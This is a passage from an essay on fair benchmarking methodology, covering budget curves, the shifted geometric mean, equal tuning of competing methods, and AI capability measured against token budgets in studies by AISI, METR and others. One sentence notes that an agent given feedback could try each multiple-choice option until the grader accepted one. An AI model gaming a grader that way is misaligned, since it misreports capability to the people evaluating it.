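The cactus plot avoids the problem. It shows the share of tasks that a method solves within a given absolute amount of compute, as defined in the slides of the university course LINFO2266, so other methods don't affect its curve. When each task is either solved or unsolved, the plot is a budget curve. In the example, A solves one task within 1 million tokens and B solves two, while both solve all three within 3 million, and testing C doesn't change these counts.

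Profiles, unlike cactus plots, show whether two systems use fewer tokens on the same tasks. Suppose each system solves one of two tasks with 1 million tokens and the other with 10 million. Their cactus plots are identical, but their profiles show whether the 1-million-token task is the same for both. If it isn't, a user who can send each task to the system that needs fewer tokens for it will use only 2 million tokens in total instead of 11 million.

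### The shifted geometric mean

Hans Mittelmann has long published comparisons of optimisation software, and Dolan and Moré used some of his results to demonstrate their method. On his website, Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, says that he does not use performance profiles and uses the shifted geometric mean instead. For costs t₁ to tₙ and a shift s, it is:

shifted geometric mean = [(t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

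With s = 0, the shifted geometric mean is the ordinary geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a large ratio on an easy task can outweigh a much larger saving in tokens on a hard one. Suppose that system P needs 1,000 tokens for an easy task and 2 million for a hard one, while Q needs 10,000 and 1 million. The geometric mean is about 45,000 tokens for P and 100,000 for Q, so P looks more than twice as efficient, although it uses only 9,000 fewer tokens on the easy task and a million more on the hard one. With a shift of 100,000 tokens, the mean is about 361,000 for P and 248,000 for Q.

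A third method can't change the order of the other two in this mean, because each method's figure depends only on its own costs. The size of the shift can change it, however. These are the means for the three systems in the earlier table, in millions of tokens:

| Shift | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| 1 million | 2.17 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 10 million | 2.30 | 1.63 | 2.77 |

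C goes from first place to last as the shift grows, because a larger shift brings the result closer to the ordinary average, where C's 10 million tokens on task 1 count heavily. A sensible shift is a number of tokens that users would consider negligible, and the tester should choose it before the runs.

Failed runs remain a problem. If testers count each one at its full budget, the mean depends on that budget, as expected running time does.

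### A rule for reporting

The main result should be each system's budget curve, which doesn't depend on which other systems are in the comparison. To support a claim that one system needs less compute than another, the tester can add a performance profile of those two systems alone and the number of tasks each one failed. If readers need a single figure for compute use, the tester can give the shifted geometric mean, along with the shift, the number of failures and the amount of compute assigned to failures. The tester should also include the full table of compute use, so that anyone who doubts the choice of systems or shift can redo the calculation.

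The tester should also split the results by type of task wherever the types differ much in number or difficulty. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, so Django tasks count for nearly half of a system's overall score. If one system is better on Django and another on everything else, the tester should publish both results before averaging them, and explain the weights in any average.

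## Give competing methods equal tuning and resources

Most heuristics have settings, and a single one can change how strong a competing method looks. LKH-3, a classical program for the travelling salesman problem, begins with a preparatory phase whose default length depends on the number of cities. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave this phase a shorter, fixed length. On instances with 10,000 to 100,000 cities, LKH-3's average time to find its best tour then fell from 14,600 to 10,800 seconds, and its average gap fell from 0.08% to 0.05%. Comparing a new method with the default version on these instances would therefore have understated how fast and accurate LKH-3 can be.

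### Strong rivals and a simple one

Barr and colleagues advise researchers to test a new heuristic against the best competing methods. They also want comparisons with well-known methods that are no longer the best, because these give readers a point of reference. Like Johnson, they prefer running the rival programs on the same machine to relying on published times. Ideally, they say, one expert would program all the methods, but they accept that this often isn't possible.

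If a heuristic makes random choices and has no established rival, they suggest random restarts as a baseline. The baseline starts from a random solution and improves it with the same kind of small change that the new heuristic uses. When no such change helps, it starts again from another random solution. The new heuristic should clearly beat this baseline to justify its added complexity.

A fair baseline for an AI agent is the plain model, run repeatedly with the same total number of tokens. Suppose a developer adds planning and reviewing steps to a model, and the agent solves 40% of tasks using 10 million tokens on each. The plain model solves a task 6% of the time using 1 million tokens. Ten fresh attempts by the plain model would solve 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%, of tasks if the tasks are equally hard and a reliable checker picks out the right answers. The added steps would then be worse than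 simple repetition.

### The cost of tuning

Johnson objects to settings that a researcher has adjusted by hand for each instance. If the settings are the same for every instance, the researcher need only report them. If they differ, Johnson requires a well-defined procedure for choosing them, and the reported running times must include the time this procedure takes. Otherwise the paper understates the time a user would need for a new instance.

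Barr and colleagues are more lenient than Johnson. If a paper reports the best result from several settings, they accept the average running time over all the settings, or separate times for a standard and a hand-tuned version. If a researcher tries 20 settings on an instance for 10 minutes each and reports the best result, the average is 10 minutes, but Johnson's rule counts all 200. Johnson's figure is more useful, because a user could not know in advance which setting would work best.

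Barr and colleagues ask for an estimate of how long a method took to tune. They note that some heuristics take a week or two to write and a month or two to tune. They also ask how sensitive the results are to small changes in the settings, since a method that works only at exact settings will need retuning on new problems.

### Hooker's case against races

None of this settles how much tuning the competing methods should get, and Hooker saw no answer to that question. Even if everybody agreed to use general-purpose "vanilla" settings, the developer of a new program would still have to decide which settings count as vanilla for it, and no developer would deliberately choose settings that do badly on the standard test problems.

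Unequal labour is also an obstacle to fair comparison. By 1995, commercial programs for the simplex method contained decades of work. Hooker cites a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that researchers might have judged interior-point methods, such as Karmarkar's algorithm, too unpromising to pursue if those methods had arrived a couple of years later, after the simplex programs had improved.

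Hooker also argued that a perfectly fair contest between polished programs would teach researchers little, because the programs differ in many ways and nobody can tell which difference produced the win. He proposed comparing programs that are identical except for the feature under study.

Hooker's example concerns the satisfiability problem. Many programs for it choose a variable, set it to true and then to false, and simplify the formulas that remain. Hooker and V. Vinay studied the rules for choosing the variable. One hypothesis was that good rules look for the branch most likely to contain a solution, and the other was that they simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. Hooker and Vinay built mathematical models of both. Experiments refuted the predictions of the first model and agreed with those of the second. The programs were deliberately plain and slower than some in the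 literature, so the study contributed nothing by the usual standard of speed. But it helped explain why some rules work better than others, which comparing running times alone could not do.

Such experiments study the settings themselves, so the question of how to tune them doesn't arise. The researcher runs many settings and reports the effect of each.

This requires more runs. Testing six optional features one at a time takes seven versions of a program, the basic one and one with each feature. But features can interact, and testing every combination takes 64 versions. With ten runs on each of 50 instances, that makes 32,000 runs. Hooker had in mind programs that a single researcher could run overnight on a workstation. AI developers have enough compute to run such experiments on prompts and token limits. For training methods, they usually have enough only to run them on small models, and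 an effect found there may not hold for large ones.

A buyer also can't learn from controlled experiments which finished product is better. Hooker accepts this and recommends races for development and experiments for research. Checking a claim that one AI system is ahead of another requires a race, and therefore some workable version of equal tuning.

### Weak baselines in fluid mechanics

Research on fluid mechanics shows how much comparisons with weak competing methods can distort a whole literature. Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as velocity change over space and time. Standard programs divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate but slower calculation. Researchers have trained neural networks to produce similar answers faster.

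McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of neural networks for solving partial differential equations with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 reported that the network was faster. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 made the comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for the equation. They found that 60 of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these two tests. They judged 14 fair and two doubtful.

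One highly cited article broke the first rule. Its network took 0.005 seconds and the standard program 2.2 seconds, but the standard program used a fine grid and was far more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim ran a different standard method on a grid coarse enough to match the network's accuracy, and the network's speed advantage fell from the article's figure of up to 1,000 times to 7 times. Even this comparison used unequal hardware, with the network on a graphics processor and the standard method on a laptop's ordinary processor.

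Another article broke the second rule. It reported that a learned program achieved a speedup of 40 to 80 times over one standard method, but a better standard method is more than 80 times as fast as that one on the same type of chip. The learned program was slightly slower than the better method.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. The standard method won seven, and the network won the other three by a smaller margin than before. Most of the ten came from highly cited articles about simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The 79% depends on their judgement. They invited all the authors to point out errors and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Six of the replies disagreed with them. The replies led them to change six of their 76 entries.

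Their formula for the break-even point puts Johnson's rule about tuning time into practice. A trained network is worth using only if it saves more time than it took to generate the training data and train it:

break-even number of uses = (data time + training time) ÷ [t × (1 − 1/s)]

Here t is the time the standard method needs for one calculation of equal accuracy, and s is the network's speedup. Suppose data and training take 120 hours (7,200 minutes), the standard method takes one minute and the network is ten times as fast. The network saves 0.9 minutes per use, so it makes up the time spent on data and training after 7,200 ÷ 0.9 = 8,000 uses. If it is only twice as fast, that takes 14,400 uses.

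### Learned and classical routing programs

Ba and colleagues found weak baselines in research on learned routing programs, which use neural networks to plan tours. They report that the classical programs in most of this literature lag behind the best available. For their own tests they chose strong ones, along with two very simple methods. Nearest neighbour always travels to the closest unvisited city. Random insertion adds cities in random order, each where it lengthens the tour least. These are results from 228 public instances of the travelling salesman problem:

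| Method | Type | Average gap, all instances | Average gap, 10,000 to 100,000 cities | Average time, 10,000 to 100,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | simple | 25.9% | 25.0% | 23 s |
| Random insertion | simple | 14.1% | 16.4% | 9 s |
| L2C-Insert, one pass | learned | 16.8% | 30.9% | 145 s |
| L2R | learned | 8.1% | 8.5% | 153 s |
| DRHG | learned | 1.7% | 4.5% | 3,004 s |
| LKH-3, shortened first phase | classical | 0.02% | 0.05% | 10,800 s |

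L2C-Insert, which builds tours by insertion with a trained network, did worse on average than random insertion and took longer. DRHG was the best learned method that finished every instance. On the largest instances it stopped much earlier than LKH-3, so their results there are not a comparison at equal time. On instances with fewer than 10,000 cities, LKH-3 was both faster and closer to the best known tours.

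The tuning rules in these tests both help and hinder the learned programs. Ba and colleagues tried every published version of each network and reported the best, but they turned off optional extra search and did no further training. Most of the networks had been trained on evenly scattered cities, unlike those in many of the test instances.

*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) reports better results for networks trained on the kind of instance they later face. One of them, SGBS, found vehicle routes 4.22% shorter than those of the classical program HGS in the same 50 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with tests by Thyssens and colleagues on instances with 100 to 297 customers, where HGS came within 2% of the best known routes in 12 to 36 seconds, a twentieth of its time limit. To beat HGS by 4.22% on similar instances, SGBS would have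 had to beat the best known routes by more than 2%. Either the instances were very different, or HGS ran under much less favourable conditions.

Thyssens and colleagues criticise the common practice in this field of reporting the total time for a whole set of instances. This favours networks, which solve many instances at once on a graphics processor, over classical programs that solve them one at a time on an ordinary processor. It also ignores when each program found its answer. Suppose a classical program finds its final routes after 0.2 seconds but runs on to a preset limit of 100 seconds, while a network finishes in 5. By total time the network is 20 times as fast, even though the classical program found its answer 25 times sooner.

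When Thyssens and colleagues gave every method a time limit for each instance, HGS had an average final gap of 0.004% and the best learned method 0.67%. HGS also ranked first on the primal integral, which rewards finding good routes early, but two learned methods swapped places. SGBS had a better final gap than NeuroLS (3.81% to 5.81%) but a worse integral (4.65 to 4.03). They swapped in large part because the integral counts any gap above 10% as 10, and NeuroLS had a gap of 47% on one of the 19 sets of instances. Without that set, NeuroLS would also have had the better final gap, 3.5% compared with 4.0% for SGBS.

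### The chip-placement dispute

In the chip-placement dispute, each side accuses the other of an unfair comparison. Chip designers place macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, so that the chip is small and fast and uses little power. In June 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature* that uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. They claimed that in under six hours it produced placements at least as good as those of human experts.

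Google released neither code nor data at the time, as Cheng, Kahng and colleagues note in the slides for their 2023 conference paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. It published code in January 2022, but some parts were still missing. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt key missing parts, created public test cases and ran Google's code alongside other methods. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, later reviewed this and other evidence and concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, commercial software and the search method simulated annealing.

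Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google. They say that Cheng and colleagues did not run the method as *Nature* described it, and they list four differences:

- The network had no pre-training, which means practice on other chip designs before it starts on a new one.
- The run used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for the network, and half as many graphics processors.
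- The run stopped before the network had finished improving.
- The test cases did not represent modern chips.

They add that Markov did not disclose that he had co-authored one of the papers he reviewed. They created the method, so they are not neutral either. They point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses the method for its own chips. That shows that the method is useful, but not that it beats its rivals at equal compute.

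Cheng, Kahng and colleagues respond to several of these points in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They test Google's later AlphaChip release both from scratch and with fine-tuning, study Google's guidance on pre-training, and add test cases for more advanced chips. They also strengthen the simulated annealing by running it on several processor threads and replacing weaker searches with copies of more promising ones. They still list the method's pre-training and its performance on larger designs as unconfirmed.

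Outsiders could not check the 2021 claim when it appeared because neither the code nor the data was public. The 2023 tests left out pre-training, which was part of the 2021 method, so their results don't refute that claim. They apply only to training from scratch with the resources used.

The effect of the missing hardware remains in dispute. Using fewer processes to gather experience slows a run down, but the result need not be worse if the run continues until it has gathered as much experience. Plotting placement quality against experience until the curve levels off would show whether the run stopped too early. Plotting quality against compute for both this method and simulated annealing would show which does better at each budget.

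Pre-training also uses compute, and McGreivy and Hakim's formula applies to it. Suppose that pre-training takes as much compute as 20 placements from scratch and then cuts the compute for each new placement to a quarter. It would save compute overall from the 27th placement on. That might be worthwhile for a company that designs many chips, but it would not be for a company with one chip.

### AlgoPerf's two tuning rules

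AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry group MLCommons, offers a practical answer to Hooker's question. It compares training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters. All entries train the same networks on the same data and hardware, a machine with eight Nvidia V100 chips. The contest measures how long a network takes to reach a fixed target on validation data, examples held back from training. The main contest has eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and the organisers use performance profiles to combine the results. They also test entries on altered versions of the tasks that the entrants have not seen.

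Entrants can choose between two tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supply one range of settings for all the tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it, train with each and count the fastest run. Under self-tuning, an entry gets no outside adjustment, so any search for good settings counts toward its measured time.

Self-tuning meets Johnson's demand that reported times include the time for adjustment. External tuning doesn't, because an entry may use nearly five times the compute implied by its official time. It is still fair between entrants, since all get five tries. Neither rule counts the work entrants did before submission, so tuning is equal only after that point.

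The first competition, with results in 2024, drew 18 entries from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning and trained networks about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned version of the widely used Adam algorithm. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning, where it was about 8% faster than the baseline.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024, entrants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to 3.28. They may change the network's design as well as the training algorithm. A new entry has to beat the old record on the same hardware.

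The starting program took 45 minutes. A better learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, and a new way of encoding word positions cut this to 31.4 minutes. Muon, a new training algorithm, then cut it to 24.9. The version with Muon was 1.8 times as fast as the starting program but only 1.26 times as fast as the improved one. Crediting Muon with the whole saving would repeat the mistake that McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid mechanics.

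Speedrun entrants got below three minutes in January 2025 and reached about two minutes by the end of the year. These times exclude the failed experiments behind each record. Since everyone tunes for the same target, a record is also weak evidence of how fast the same recipe would be on another task. Results on AlgoPerf's eight tasks and unseen variants are better evidence of a general improvement. Still, the speedrun is cheap enough for many people to enter, and developers have since used Muon to train much larger models.

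### Equal elicitation for AI models

When testers compare finished AI models, the equivalent of tuning is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and attempts they use to draw out what a model can do. A tester who has spent months with one model and an afternoon with another is repeating the old mistake of comparing a tuned heuristic with an untuned one.

Extra tuning can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts with one model and a single prompt with another. The prompts are all equally good, but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points above the average. The tester should therefore choose prompts on practice tasks and run the final comparison on different tasks, which removes the gain from luck but keeps any real improvement.

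Some of these resources are easy to equalise, and others the tester can only report:

| Resource | How to equalise it | What to report if that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | Same budget in a unit that suits both models | Each model's actual use |
| Attempts and feedback | Same number of tries and the same information about whether an answer is right | Separate scores with and without the extra help |
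| Prompt development | Same number of trial prompts and the same compute for testing them | Number of prompts, hours and compute for each model |
| Tools | Same access to code, search and files | Which tools each model had and which failed |
| Agent software | Same software for both, then the best available for each | Both sets of scores |
| Fine-tuning for the task | Same data and training compute | Which models the tester could not fine-tune |

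Testers should compare models twice, once with the same agent software and once with the best agent software for each model. Shared software may suit one model better, particularly if that model's developer trained it with similar software. Using each model's best software avoids that problem, but part of the difference may then come from the software. If one model leads in both comparisons, the choice of software probably isn't the reason. If the order changes, testers should report that the result depends on the software.

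AlgoPerf's two tuning rules would also work for comparing AI models. Under an external-tuning rule, each developer would submit five configurations, and the tester would try all five on practice tasks and use the best one in the final test. Under a self-tuning rule, every model would get the same plain instructions, and any tokens it used to search for a better approach would count towards its budget.

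Testers can't equalise everything, because developers know their own models better than outsiders do and may have access to versions or settings that nobody else can use. When testers can't match prompt development exactly, they should give the extra prompts and hours to the model they expect to lose. If they expect A to beat B, they should give B more. If A still wins, the unequal effort can't explain its lead. If B wins, they have learned only that the ranking may depend on elicitation, and they need further runs in which A gets as much effort as B.

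## Report capability as a function of inference compute

Even when two models get equal prompts and tools, their ranking may depend on the token limit, so testers should plot each model's score against its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for 12 models on seven benchmarks in June 2026.

Their main experiment covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model ran ten times on every task in five benchmarks. In five of the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. All runs used the same agent software. When the text an agent had to reread passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, so a run could continue for millions of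 tokens. The limits ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run and counted input, output and reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before answering).

The other two benchmarks come from earlier AISI tests, which always gave feedback. Ten models attempted the 71 hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million.

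### From single runs to a curve

For each run i, the score credited at t tokens is:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if the run has reached its best score sᵢ within t tokens, and 0 otherwise

The budget curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. When a task is either solved or not, S(t) is the share of runs that found the right answer within t tokens. Suppose four of five runs find it after 0.4, 0.9, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the fifth run never does. The curve rises to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at those points and stays at 80%. This is a time-to-target distribution measured in tokens, and censored runs, such as the fifth, keep it below 100%.

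A benchmark's curve pools many tasks, so it rises partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because runs of the same task vary by chance. The curve also depends on when runs stop. If an agent kept repeating the same answer, its run was stopped early, and the curve counts that run as a failure at every larger budget. A run that stopped after 300,000 tokens therefore counts as a failure at 10 million, although nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with the extra tokens.

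The formula exaggerates the benefit of extra tokens on HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit. A run that scores 0.5 after 10,000 tokens and 0.6 after 2 million counts as zero until it reaches 2 million.

Models that reason without tools can be tested with less compute. *LLM Complexity* (2026) generates one reasoning text of 16,000 tokens for each problem, cuts it at several shorter lengths and has the model answer from each shortened text. Every point on the curve comes from the same text, so random variation between texts doesn't obscure the differences between budgets. But a model that knew it had only 2,000 tokens might have reasoned differently. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, sees the same problem in agents.

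### How much the usual limits miss

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own limit with the score at the highest limit that published tests usually allow. The last column of this table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
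|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line, may understate the benefit of extra tokens, because the study raised the limit by only 37% and the curve was still climbing steeply. The usual token limit is also uncertain, because published tests of TerminalBench limit time instead. McFadyen and colleagues converted those time limits to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

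The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is an average of 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference to the gain.

Readers often can't tell which limit applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not state how many runs each task had.

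### Testing for a plateau

A score that has stopped rising supports a stronger claim than one that is still going up. To tell them apart, the study uses the growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(limit) − S(half the limit)] ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 weak and treat the curve as having plateaued. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve meets this criterion if it rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. For example, a rise from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.2% at 10 million gives 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.7, which counts as a plateau, whereas a rise to 61% gives 3.3, which does not.

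By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

The threshold is very small for tests of this size. FrontierMath has 12 tasks in the study, so each curve is based on 60 runs, and one late success adds 1.7 points. That alone gives a growth of 5.5 and a verdict of "still improving". On the benchmarks with 100 tasks, two late successes among 500 runs are enough for that verdict. A confidence interval around the growth would make the test more reliable, and a tester could report "unclear" when the interval includes 1.

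A plateau also doesn't show why a model stopped improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. The oldest seems to have run out of ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. A plateau doesn't rule out a later rise either. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 20 million and counted only complete attacks would have plotted a flat line at zero.

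### Reach, efficiency and reliability

When a newer model's curve is higher, the extra score can come from solving new tasks, using fewer tokens per task or failing less often on tasks the older model sometimes solved. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs), efficiency (the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks) and reliability (the share of runs on those tasks that succeed).

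They used regressions to estimate how each changed between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +49 | a quarter as many | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | a third fewer | +15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | a fifth fewer | +10 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
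| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | half as many | no clear change |

Most of the progress came from newer models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. This matters for forecasts that treat progress as a steady fall in the compute needed for a fixed result, because a newer model often solves tasks that the older one could not solve at any tested compute budget. The FrontierMath row has the weakest evidence because it rests on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

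The efficiency column measures each model only on the tasks it can solve, so it compares models on different tasks. Newer models solve harder tasks, which probably need more tokens, so this may hide some of their savings. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. Newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks, though on the hacking exercises the saving shrank from a factor of 4 to 2.5. FrontierMath had only four tasks that every model could solve, too few to analyse.

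Reach and reliability are also harder to separate than the table makes them look. A model that solves a task in 20% of runs has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. If a newer model solves it in 50% of runs, that chance is 81%. Measured reach therefore goes up even though the newer model is only more reliable.

### What depends on the protocol

Letting an agent submit more than once raised the score on every benchmark. Extra submissions can't lower the score, because the study credits the best answer. The next table also shows the results of splitting the same total budget into ten short runs instead of using it for one long run. A task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, which assumes that someone can recognise the right answer.

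| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting (points) | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

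(For these comparisons, an answer on HealthBench counts as solved if it scores above the median.)

Short runs help most on the two benchmarks where a model answers a question from what it knows. On the other three, the agent has to write and test code, and splitting the budget helps only once a run has several million tokens. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of short runs, because it equalises the tokens allowed, not the tokens used. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. One long run therefore usually left much of its budget unused, while ten runs could use ten times as many tokens before they all got stuck.

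The advantage of short runs also shrinks with newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester who always splits the budget would therefore understate recent progress on that benchmark.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with feedback could have tried each option until the grader accepted one.

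A language model graded that exam, and repeated attempts give an unreliable grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. Two stronger models regraded a sample to check for this. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, but it had rejected 22 of 184 right ones. The gains from repeated attempts are therefore real, and the true scores are probably a little higher.

### Time horizons and token limits

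METR reports a time horizon rather than a benchmark score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly by paying people to do it. Most of the tasks involve software. Each model then makes six runs at every task, up to a token and time limit. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human working time at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

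horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets equals 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, and of 6 hours if β is 2.

The formula contains no token limit, but h depends on one. AISI calculated 80% horizons for its hacking exercises at two limits. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's leading models was also about 60% steeper at the larger limit. A trend that doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at 2.5 million tokens, would double about every 2.9 months if it were 60% steeper. (The earlier estimate covers a longer period, so this is only a rough guide.)

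Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum grew in proportion to the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At a power of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million rules out every task longer than two and a half hours. AISI's own examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted power allows, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

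METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, and it stated in its original 2025 paper that the limits were high enough for success rates to level off. AISI's result comes from different tasks and doesn't show that METR's horizons are too low. But readers can't see METR's check, and METR could give them evidence by publishing each horizon at the full token limit and at half of it.

Evaluators may also set a low limit deliberately. In a post that METR quotes, AISI explains that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its hacking tests are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps an easy set of tasks useful for ranking models, but it also makes the horizon partly a measure of efficiency.

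METR has also tried a measure that uses the whole curve, called the expenditure horizon. It is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make the training program 1% faster. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already fast version. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human estimate, on which the horizons depend, is very uncertain.

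### Cost on public leaderboards

ARC Prize, which runs contests on puzzles that people can solve without training, publishes cost beside score. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different reasoning settings, which gives a rough budget curve. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a system that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 demonstration for $2,986. Developers can study the public puzzles in advance, so that result doesn't show that a similar sum would buy a similar score on hidden ones.

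For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, they mark the agents that no other agent beats on both accuracy and dollar cost, then do the same for accuracy and token use. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On the leaderboard's website, the Princeton team warns that one agent can cost 100 times as much as another and be only 1% better.

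This line of best agents differs from a budget curve because each agent contributes a single point, at whatever it happened to spend. The runs used about 115,000 tokens on average, a small fraction of AISI's limits. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A curve that plots the score of the best answer so far cannot show such a drop, which is a good reason to publish the final answer's score as well.

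### Objections

Cost is the most serious objection. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and each gets five runs of up to 10 million tokens, one curve can take 5 billion tokens. That is twice what Kapoor and colleagues used for their whole leaderboard, and it would cost about $80,000 at their average price. Most runs end early, so the actual cost is lower. It is also fair to compare the cost with what the tasks are worth. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark whose tasks would each take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages. Running an agent costs at most a few dollars per task. Testers who can't afford the full range can run a random subset of tasks at the largest limit, and AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

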